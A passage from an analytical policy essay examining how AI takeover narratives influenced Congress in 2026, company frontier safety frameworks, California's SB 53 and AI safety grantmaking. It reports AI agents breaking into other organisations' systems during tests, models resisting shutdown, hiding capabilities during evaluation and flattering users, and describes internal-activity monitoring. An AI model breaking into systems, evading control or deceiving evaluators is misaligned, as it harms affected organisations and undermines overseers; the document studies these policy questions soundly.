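That summer, several leading AI companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. These incidents are the main alternative explanation for what Congress did in September, and several of the responses began with them.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill days after OpenAI's disclosure (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Even that incident may not have been the original reason for the bill, since the draft text is dated 13 July, ten days before the bill was introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). At a Senate Commerce hearing the week after the disclosure, Maria Cantwell raised both the break-in and the danger of AI-designed pathogens, according to the Senate Commerce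 Committee. The September accord also had a predecessor, a voluntary framework that the White House agreed with the leading AI companies when they met in early August (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

Some responses had more than one cause. Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI on 10 September with a letter of 16 questions about the July break-in, and used the new extinction warnings to strengthen his case (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Sanders likewise described his briefing as covering both the recent incident and AI's "extraordinary dangers".

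The strongest evidence that Coxon changed something is the bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. Anonymous sources familiar with the talks said his resignation was a large part of the motive, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Nobody had yet introduced the bill when they said this.

The midterm elections were less than two months away, which gave members of Congress a reason to speak about AI but almost no time to pass laws. Representative Bill Foster said AI was often the top issue for voters in his district. Many Democrats were already promising action in 2027 if they won. An election can therefore lead to many statements and few laws even without a takeover story.

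### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Coxon's post came after the kill-switch bill, the August request for hearings, and Sanders and Casar's announcement of a ban, so it can't have caused any of them. Even the responses that followed the post might have happened anyway, because the break-ins were still in the news and the election was getting closer.

A proper natural experiment would need a comparison group, such as similar legislators who knew about the break-ins but hadn't heard Coxon's warning. Such a group would be hard to find, because Coxon's post had more than 110 million views. Legislatures in countries without an election that autumn could help separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the election, but not from the effect of the break-ins, which were also news abroad.

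The seven weeks between the kill-switch bill and Coxon's post are more useful for separating the effect of the break-ins from that of the warnings, because members of Congress knew about at least some of the break-ins by then but had not heard his warning. If the share of hearings and bills about jobs fell in those weeks and then stayed level, the break-ins would be the more likely cause. A further fall after 8 September would suggest that the warnings contributed. The comparison is difficult because Congress holds few hearings during its August recess.

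The two causes may also have worked together. In the Engagious focus groups, participants took catastrophic risk more seriously after hearing about a real incident, and legislators may have reacted to Coxon in the same way. If so, the response cannot be clearly divided into a part caused by the story and a part caused by the events.

Nineteen members, all Democrats, signed the August letter. After 8 September, dozens of members called for action, including a few more Republicans, and Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was helping to negotiate a safety bill. The warnings therefore probably widened support for measures against loss of control, most of which other members had already proposed. Whether that support reduced attention to jobs or child safety will be easier to judge from the committee calendars of 2027, when members will have time to choose between these issues.

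## What company safety frameworks and safety laws cover

AI companies wrote rules for their own dangerous models before Congress passed any. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Unlike a speech at a hearing, a framework can delay a product, so its thresholds show which dangers a company has agreed to let interfere with its business.

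### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the steps in the most detail. Staff first identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum ability each would require. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the threshold is a model that gives people with low or medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Staff then test new models against a lower alert level, so that a model doesn't reach the threshold unnoticed between tests. If a model reaches the threshold, Google adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, verifying users and protecting the model's files from theft. Google can release the model to the public only after its own reviewers approve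 a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

That last step leaves a lot to judgement. Google can count it in a model's favour if a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since one more such model adds little danger. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the latest changes but criticises Google for still relying on its own judgement, with limited accountability to others.

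OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, since it could do damage before any customer uses it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its Astra model was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

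Anthropic now commits to less when a model reaches a threshold. Until February 2026, it promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay its most capable models if it is clearly ahead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors can make that argument and its own safety measures fall short of theirs. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, argues that honesty about these limits is better than promises the company wouldn't keep, but warns that other companies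 may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Which risks have thresholds

Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Google's version 3.1 dates from April. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, but the published text it used for its September decision on Astra was version 2, from April 2025. The table compares these three versions.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
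|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, two levels | Yes | Yes, two levels |
| Cyber attack | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes, two levels |
| Loss of control | Yes, for sabotage by misaligned systems | No; a research topic only | Yes, at a lower tier |
| Manipulation | No | No; dropped in 2025 | Yes, but exploratory |
| Economic displacement | No | No | No |
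| Concentration of power | No | No | No |
| Dependence on AI | No | No | No |

The risks in the last three rows are closest to gradual erosion, and no company has a threshold for any of them. Four risks have thresholds at two or more companies, and two of those, weapons and cyber attack, are forms of misuse.

Concentration of power comes up indirectly. Anthropic wants a threshold for automated research partly because fast progress in fields such as weapons and robotics could upset the global balance of power. Once AI can do that research, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing the system. These controls would help prevent a coup by insiders, but they wouldn't stop a company from becoming too powerful by selling a product everyone wanted.

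Google DeepMind also writes that automated AI research could increase "misalignment, misuse and structural risks", but its two thresholds for that research depend only on whether AI has substantially sped it up or could fully automate it.

### What companies have added and dropped

OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, when it introduced five tests for which dangers to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet these tests. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025)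 reports that the company planned to deal with manipulation through its terms of service and by watching for abuse after release.

Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he accepts that society has to provide much of the defence against persuasion, but he doesn't think that excuses OpenAI from looking for the risk. Monitoring suits an influence campaign, which needs thousands of messages and leaves traces. It would work much less well against a model at the old Critical threshold, which could talk almost anyone into almost anything and might also persuade the people monitoring it.

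The same revision reduced OpenAI's coverage of some dangers in the takeover story. OpenAI stopped tracking model autonomy as a category and moved several parts of it, such as a model's ability to copy itself or hide what it can do during tests, to a list of research topics. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category. It also wrote much more about misaligned models used inside the company, a subject the old version covered in one sentence, according to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

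Anthropic had made a similar change in October 2024. Its first policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive on its own. The company decided that this ability, at the level it was considering, wasn't dangerous enough to justify those safeguards, and made it a reason for further testing instead. In the same update, it added a threshold for automated AI research.

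Google's 2024 safety framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google added a category for "harmful manipulation" and began to address models that might resist being shut down, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

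Google's manipulation threshold applies to models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and would probably cause severe harm by doing so. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It argues against very expensive security for such models because the harm would arrive more slowly and society could defend itself. Companies rarely cite the slowness of a harm as a reason for lighter precautions. But Google still recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks.

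### Europe's code and California's law

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires them to assess four systemic risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first draft, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination and automated AI research, but the final version lists neither as a separate risk.

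The Code can also cover slow harm. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk can be a harmful effect on society as a whole, and the harm doesn't have to cause a minimum number of deaths or happen all at once. Companies must also look for risks beyond the four it specifies, and the Code mentions economic security and concentration of power as possibilities. Speed is one of the features that can make a risk systemic under the Code, but so is difficulty of reversal.

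A company could therefore add dependence on AI to its list, but OpenAI has not. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written in May 2026 to satisfy the Code and California's law, uses only the Code's four categories. Manipulation is one of them, so it returned to an OpenAI framework a year after the company had dropped it, apparently because European rules required it. OpenAI gives detailed risk levels for the other three categories but none for manipulation, repeating its view that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand.

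California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is better known by its bill number, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must have done at least one of three things:

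1. It gave expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law requires deaths and serious injuries, as well as property damage, to come from a single incident. OpenAI reads it the same way, although its summary mentions only deaths, not serious injuries. "Single incident" could be read as applying only to property damage, but the law's list of three things describes what happens in the incident. If deaths didn't have to come from a single incident, the list wouldn't apply to them either, and any foreseeable set of 51 deaths would count.

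The table applies the definition to four invented cases.

| Harm | A single incident? | Enough deaths, injuries or property loss? | On the law's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system attacks a chemical plant's computers without human oversight, and 51 people die | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbots contribute to 10,000 separate suicides over ten years | No | Only if added together | Probably not |
| AI replaces a million workers, who lose $40,000 a year each | No | Probably not; wages aren't property | No |
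| A government no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes, and stops listening to them | No | No | No |

The second case has 200 times as many deaths as the law's threshold, but each death is a separate incident. In the third, workers lose $40 billion a year, 40 times the threshold for property damage. Neither case would meet the definition even if it went on longer or the numbers were larger.

Removing the word "single" would not make the law cover gradual erosion, because it would still count only deaths, injuries and property losses, and require one of the listed kinds of conduct. A court might treat the release of one faulty model to millions of people as a single incident, but the lost jobs would still fail the tests for type of harm and conduct. The law could cover a slow decline only at its end. In Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario, the final cyberattack on power grids might qualify, but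 the years of surveillance and lost trust that made it fatal would not.

New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons or by crimes an AI system commits largely unsupervised. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

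In its own policy, Anthropic defines catastrophic risks more broadly than SB 53 does, including "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It explains in a footnote that it deals with SB 53's definition in a separate document. Gradual disempowerment could easily fit Anthropic's definition, but the company has no threshold for it. Narrow legal wording therefore can't be the only reason slow harms are missing.

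### What companies study but don't set limits on

Anthropic's leaders know about these harms. Amodei (2026) describes five groups of risk from powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The table compares them with the thresholds in his company's policy.

| Risk in Amodei's essay | Threshold at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| AI systems that act against human wishes | Yes |
| People who use AI for mass destruction | Yes, for chemical and biological weapons |
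| Governments, companies or other groups that use AI to seize power | No; partly addressed through controls on automated research |
| Lost jobs and extreme concentration of wealth | No |
| Indirect effects, such as unhealthy dependence and a loss of purpose | No |

Amodei shares the worry of Kulveit and colleagues that democracy could stop working once the economy no longer needed ordinary people. His essay came out in January 2026, and Anthropic completely rewrote its policy the following month. The new policy leaves out slow harms, but this can't be because takeover stories caused the company to overlook them, since its head had just written about them at length.

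One explanation is Amodei's view of regulation. He complains at the start of the essay that sensational voices dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 and caused a backlash. He wants governments to begin with limited rules that impose as little burden as possible. For economic harm he suggests other remedies, including better data, taxation and philanthropy. Refusing to release a model because it is good at people's jobs would be much more drastic, and the company would give up the model's revenue.

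Anthropic also pays for research on these subjects. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. One example would be a person who asks Claude what to say to a partner and sends its words unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters, and the problem seemed to grow over time. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this harm, which is a problem because Anthropic uses ratings to improve its models.

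Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The new study covers a smaller problem than that paper, since it measures whether individuals hand over their judgement, not whether governments and employers stop needing them. But it shows that companies can measure at least one part of the gradual-erosion story with data they already have.

Economic effects are even easier to study. Since 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index has tracked which occupations' tasks people use Claude for. OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, compares AI models with experienced professionals on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Neither project sets a score at which the company must hold back a model.

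Executives could still choose to stop a release because of a finding about dependence or jobs. Anthropic (2026) said in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. But no threshold at any of the three companies would require a pause because of job losses or dependence. Google's manipulation threshold comes closest, but it might not apply to many of the cases that Sharma and colleagues found, in which users asked for the advice that weakened their judgement.

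OpenAI has gone a little further in steps it has taken outside its framework. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users too much, and it later said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch. That October it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. A company can therefore treat dependence as a reason to delay a product when the harm falls on identifiable users. OpenAI has no similar test for whether society is becoming too dependent on AI.

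### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI showed that thresholds could interrupt training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's slowdown: OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it looked for more evidence that its methods produced well-behaved models.

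OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments from the internet and expand its monitoring. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity for every word or word fragment it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It hadn't been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated the model's abilities, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

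Two more delays followed. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did badly in alignment tests. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks before starting to train its next model, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had also paused releases of new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse.

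These pauses were meant to address cyberattacks, misaligned models and misuse, not to give workers or governments time to adapt. The August pause followed a real break-in and a test result, so OpenAI didn't need a vivid story about the future to justify it.

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI proposed a limit that sounds closer to the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that companies should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also expect competition between companies to help prevent concentration of power.

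Such a limit would help most against takeover, which requires AI systems that can outwit or overpower humans. It would help less against gradual erosion, because a system that is only as good as a worker can still replace that worker if it costs less. If the limit were set above human ability, most people could lose their economic influence before AI reached it.

### Why slow harms have no thresholds

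The frameworks are good evidence that vivid takeover stories alone did not decide which risks companies addressed. They cover misuse at least as well as rogue machines, with thresholds for biological weapons at all three companies and for cyberattacks at two. Anthropic and OpenAI also reduced their attention to self-copying models, the danger most like a film plot, while takeover stories were spreading.

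The takeover story has nevertheless clearly influenced the frameworks. An AI system that speeds up research harms nobody directly, so a threshold for it makes most sense if rapid progress could lead to something much more dangerous, as in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Anthropic writes that its threshold for automated research is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement".

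A broader form of the explanation is harder to rule out. Companies may focus on sudden disasters of every kind because engineered pandemics, blackouts and rogue machines are dramatic and growing dependence on AI is not. But companies that calmly judged sudden disasters to be worse or harder to reverse would choose the same list, and the frameworks don't show which reason they had.

OpenAI made ease of measurement one of its five tests for inclusion, which is more direct evidence that it matters. The tests exclude different slow harms for different reasons. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If AI cost ten million workers $40,000 a year each, the damage would be $400 billion a year, which is severe and measurable. It would probably fail the final test, because the losses would build up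 over time and governments could compensate people. Gradual disempowerment might pass that test, since it could be irreversible, but nobody yet knows how to measure it in a single model.

Companies don't apply the standard of measurability evenly, though. Anthropic has revised its definition of automated research twice in 2026 and admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI describes both manipulation and most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory, but it wrote three levels for loss of control and none for manipulation. Companies seem to keep trying when a danger from the takeover story is hard to measure, but they have responded to the difficulty of measuring manipulation by relying on something else.

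Job displacement shows the limits of this explanation even more clearly, because companies already test for it in one occupation. Anthropic tests whether its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. Google tests whether AI could replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. Either company could run the same test for accountants or nurses. They test for the replacement of their own researchers because of what faster AI research might lead to, not because those researchers would lose their jobs.

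A better version of the argument is that a threshold works only if one company's decision makes a difference. Holding back the only model that can help build a new pathogen might prevent an attack, while holding back one of several models that can do accounting would send customers to a competitor. This is probably the best practical reason for leaving jobs out. But Anthropic now says much the same about catastrophic risks, and it responded by turning its thresholds into recommendations for the whole industry rather than deleting them. It could also recommend something for jobs or dependence. It has not, which fits the view that a company's interests influence its list, since replacing human work is much of what these companies sell.

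All three companies had published frameworks more than a year before the Code or SB 53 existed, so legal liability can't explain their original choice of risks. The companies probably had some influence on lawmakers, and company and government rules now shape each other. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a template framework based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53 and the companies' existing policies. It warned that following the template would not necessarily make the risks acceptable.

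The law appears to have changed how companies treat manipulation. OpenAI restored the category in a document written for regulators, and Google added its own two months after the Code came out, though it may have planned to anyway. If the Code had listed dependence or concentration of power as required risks, companies would probably have had to write something about those too. Judging by how they handled manipulation, they might have done so without setting a threshold.

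California's law could also discourage longer lists. A large developer that breaks the promises in the framework it publishes under SB 53 can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that added a threshold for dependence to that document would take on a legal risk that its competitors had avoided. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary policies, so they could test a new threshold in the voluntary policy before a regulator can hold them to it.

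## Where grant money goes and which stories it pays for

Most foundations have no AI product to sell, so their grants are a fairer test than company frameworks of whether takeover stories draw money away from other risks. The growth in AI safety funding is easy to track, but the dangers it goes towards are harder to identify because funders seldom name them.

### The main funders

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gives away much of the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training new researchers at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

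Its biosecurity grants also rose, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by the autumn of 2026. This is the part of its budget most closely tied to preventing misuse, although some of the work would also help against a natural pandemic. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals Biosecurity* lists viruses engineered with AI tools among the biggest possible threats, along with mirror bacteria, which scientists might someday build from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Both budgets roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so biosecurity kept about 15% of the two combined. That share should have fallen if takeover stories were drawing the foundation's money away from work on misuse.

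Coefficient raised its planned 2026 funding for global health charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cheap ways to save lives, from $175 million to $1 billion, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

The other safety funders are far smaller. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives these estimates for 2024:

| Funder | AI safety funding in 2024 |
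|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million |
| US National Science Foundation | $10 million |
| OpenAI's grants for controlling superhuman AI | $9.9 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $5 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million |
| AI Safety Fund | $3 million |
| Manifund and others | $2.5 million |
| Total | $111.2 million |

The estimate for Open Philanthropy is much lower than the $168 million the foundation reports for 2024. The estimate is based on grant databases, while the foundation counts commitments, which may include grants it hadn't yet published or paid. Using the foundation's figure raises the 2024 total to about $216 million and Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to 78%.

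Adding up the funders' totals will also count some dollars twice, because some of the money passes through more than one funder. Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the money for the National Science Foundation's two-year safety programme and about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the AI Safety Fund's donors, along with Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of Skype who also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

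### Tracing the $336 million

Loi and colleagues argue that fear of superintelligence decides where resources go. They wrote that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to "AI safety research focused on alignment", citing the same LessWrong post. In the post, $336 million is Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI safety since 2017, about 12% of its giving. The post gives no separate figure for alignment. The recipients it lists include Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, and people who wanted to change careers.

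The number was also out of date when AlgorithmWatch published it in September 2025, since Coefficient committed more than that in 2025 alone. There was more money than Loi and colleagues realised, but it is less clear that the money went to alignment.

The post can't show whether present harms receive too little funding, because its author deliberately left out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. Loi and colleagues also write that research on long-term existential risk takes up a substantial portion of alignment funding, citing job advertisements that Anthropic and OpenAI had posted by 29 August 2025. Those advertisements show whom two companies wanted to hire at the time and reveal little about what foundations fund.

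### Sorting one fund's grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 grants worth $34.33 million. Twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, estimated how much good each extra dollar to an applicant would do. Tallinn decided how much to trust each evaluator, software combined the estimates, and he could then adjust the results.

The evaluators included several people who had written about the risks, among them Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

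None of these grants gets a label under a strict application of the rule used earlier for speeches and laws, because the stated purpose of every one is "general support", sometimes followed by the name of a project. The next best option is to label a grant by the work its recipient is best known for, but that is reliable for only a few of them.

| Label | Recipients | Grants | Dollars | Share of dollars |
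|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | AI Futures Project; Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2 | $3.64 million | 10.6% |
| Misuse | SecureDNA; SecureBio | 2 | $2.25 million | 6.6% |
| Gradual erosion | ACS Research | 1 | $0.71 million | 2.1% |
| Unclear | All others | 83 | $27.73 million | 80.8% |

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, received the largest grant of the round, $2,035,000. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. SecureDNA and SecureBio try to stop people from making dangerous pathogens. Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, leads ACS Research.

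Work on takeover received about five times as much money as work on gradual erosion, but only twice as many grants. Neither ratio is reliable with so few grants. More than a quarter of the round is also conditional, because it consists of promises to match other people's donations, including $1,392,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000 and $306,000 of the $706,000 for ACS Research.

The larger problem is classifying alignment research. Eleven of the "unclear" grants, worth $4.17 million, went to people and groups that mainly do technical alignment research or train others to do it: FAR AI, PIBBSS, the Eisenstat Research Program, MATS, Timaeus, CORAL, two AFFINE projects, and the researchers John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor. A method that keeps an AI system honest would help against takeover and might also help against the failure Paul Christiano described, in which systems pursue whatever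 people can measure. How these grants are labeled therefore greatly affects how much money each story appears to receive.

| Treatment of the eleven alignment grants | Takeover | Gradual erosion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them unlabelled | $3.6 million | $0.7 million | 5 to 1 |
| Count them all as takeover | $7.8 million | $0.7 million | 11 to 1 |
| Split them equally | $5.7 million | $2.8 million | 2 to 1 |
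| Count them all as gradual erosion | $3.6 million | $4.9 million | 3 to 4 |

Kulveit and colleagues would reject the last row, because they argue that institutions could stop serving people even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. For the same reason, an equal split probably gives gradual erosion too large a share. But ACS Research is an alignment group, so someone who counts all alignment work as takeover work could move its grant too, which would leave no money for gradual erosion.

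The remaining 72 grants account for more than two-thirds of the money, most of it for policy institutes, forecasters, campaigners and other groups that work on several risks at once. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorted the same round using the recipients' websites, put about $29 million under AI and $2.5 million under biosecurity. The biosecurity figure is close to the one in the misuse row above. The AI figure includes both takeover and gradual erosion, so it doesn't show how the money was split between them.

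### Money for freedom and fairness

Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has set money aside for one related subject, the concentration of power. Alongside its main competition, it runs a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, each with its own evaluators. In its 2026 call, the fund says that AI could concentrate authority in governments, corporations or elsewhere, and wealth and power in "a privileged few". It planned to spend $2 million to $4 million on each track, together a fifth of its 2026 budget.

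In 2024 the evaluators for the two tracks recommended $5.55 million, or 29% of the round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In 2025 they recommended $15.79 million, or 46%. The rise came entirely from the Freedom Track, whose evaluators gave their largest recommendation, $1,561,000, to MIRI, so it does not clearly show a rapid move towards funding work on concentration of power. The fund also warns that evaluators crossed between tracks so much in 2025 that the distinction had become less meaningful.

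Applicants could flag their own projects for either track. Projects flagged only for freedom received $1.11 million, less than a tenth of the $13.99 million that the Freedom Track's evaluators recommended. The Fairness Track's evaluators, who included Kasirzadeh, recommended $1.8 million, just under the fund's lowest estimate, while the other two tracks exceeded their highest estimates. The fund doesn't explain why. There may have been few strong applications, or Tallinn may have trusted those evaluators less.

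Other funders have also offered money for work on this subject. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for projects to reduce AI-driven concentration of power. The same year, the UK's AI Security Institute announced £8.5 million for "systemic safety", which means protecting the services and institutions that AI might disrupt. The institute's Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million. Systemic safety therefore gets a larger share of the British total than ACS Research gets of Tallinn's, but the programme also covers deepfakes and cyberattacks, which are forms of misuse.

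Foundations outside the AI safety field make a bigger difference. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years for subjects such as democracy, work, education and culture. The table starts with the $15.4 million that Tallinn's fund recommended in 2025 for projects flagged for freedom, fairness or both, then adds other funders.

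| Funders counted | Money for freedom, fairness and similar aims | All money counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $15.4 million | $34.3 million | 45% |
| The same, plus Coefficient's AI safety commitments | $15.4 million | $385 million | 4% |
| The same, plus an average year of Humanity AI | Up to $115 million | $485 million | Up to 24% |

The 4% is probably too low, since it assumes that none of Coefficient's AI safety money went to these subjects. The 24% is a ceiling, because a grant for art or schools might have little to do with who holds power. Still, a critic who looks only at safety funders and a defender who looks at all AI philanthropy could use the same records and get figures that differ sixfold.

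Neither share is limited to work on gradual disempowerment. A grant to help unions negotiate over software, for example, would also count. The earlier comparison of the value of the next dollar used invented figures, $100 million and $2 million, which can't yet be replaced with real ones.

### The reasons funders give

Funders' explanations are better evidence of a story's influence than grant totals, which can't show why someone gave money. The head of AI safety and biosecurity grants at Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for its rapid growth. The first is that AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, a judgement based on the progress of models, the rise of AI agents that write code, the revenue of AI companies and the grant head's own daily use of AI. The second is that a wave of new donations may be coming, and organisations need to grow now to spend it well.

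None of these reasons mentions a scenario or book, which is some evidence against recent takeover stories having caused the growth. But Coefficient had supported this work for years and was already convinced that AI was dangerous. The takeover story may have influenced the foundation much earlier, when it chose its causes. In that case, a faster timetable would only have increased the amounts it gave.

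In *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new safety organisations, Coefficient Giving argues that AI needs institutions like aviation's accident investigators and finance's auditors and deposit insurance. This reasoning would justify work on slow harms as easily as work on takeover. The accompanying list of ideas, *Build something important*, is limited to "potentially catastrophic risks from AI", though the foundation also invites proposals for unlisted ideas.

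Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be deceptive, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient encourages grantees like these to ask for more money for computing power. Experiments on large models are expensive, whereas a historian who studies how states came to depend on taxpayers mostly needs a salary and access to a library. Spending on takeover research could therefore be many times larger than spending on gradual erosion even if a funder thought the two equally important, which is a reason to count grants as well as dollars.

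Part of a $68 million renewal grant to Epoch AI will pay for new programmes on the economics of AI, so labelling the whole grant as takeover funding would overlook that work.

Coefficient says that staff time, more than money, now limits what it can fund. Work on different risks could therefore still compete for support even at a foundation with more money than it can spend, because a grantmaker who works on an alignment laboratory for a month can't use that month to look for people who work on gradual disempowerment. Coefficient has also simplified approval, so a typical grant needs the active agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. With so few people needed to approve a grant, their own views of the danger matter more.

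Coefficient blames most gaps on a shortage of good applications. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, which it published in December 2025, says that funders don't receive promising proposals for most of the work they would like to support, such as policy work in neglected countries and better specifications of how models should behave. A small budget may therefore reflect a lack of proposals rather than a lack of interest. But people apply for what they think a funder wants, and if most have heard that safety means preventing takeover, few will propose anything else.

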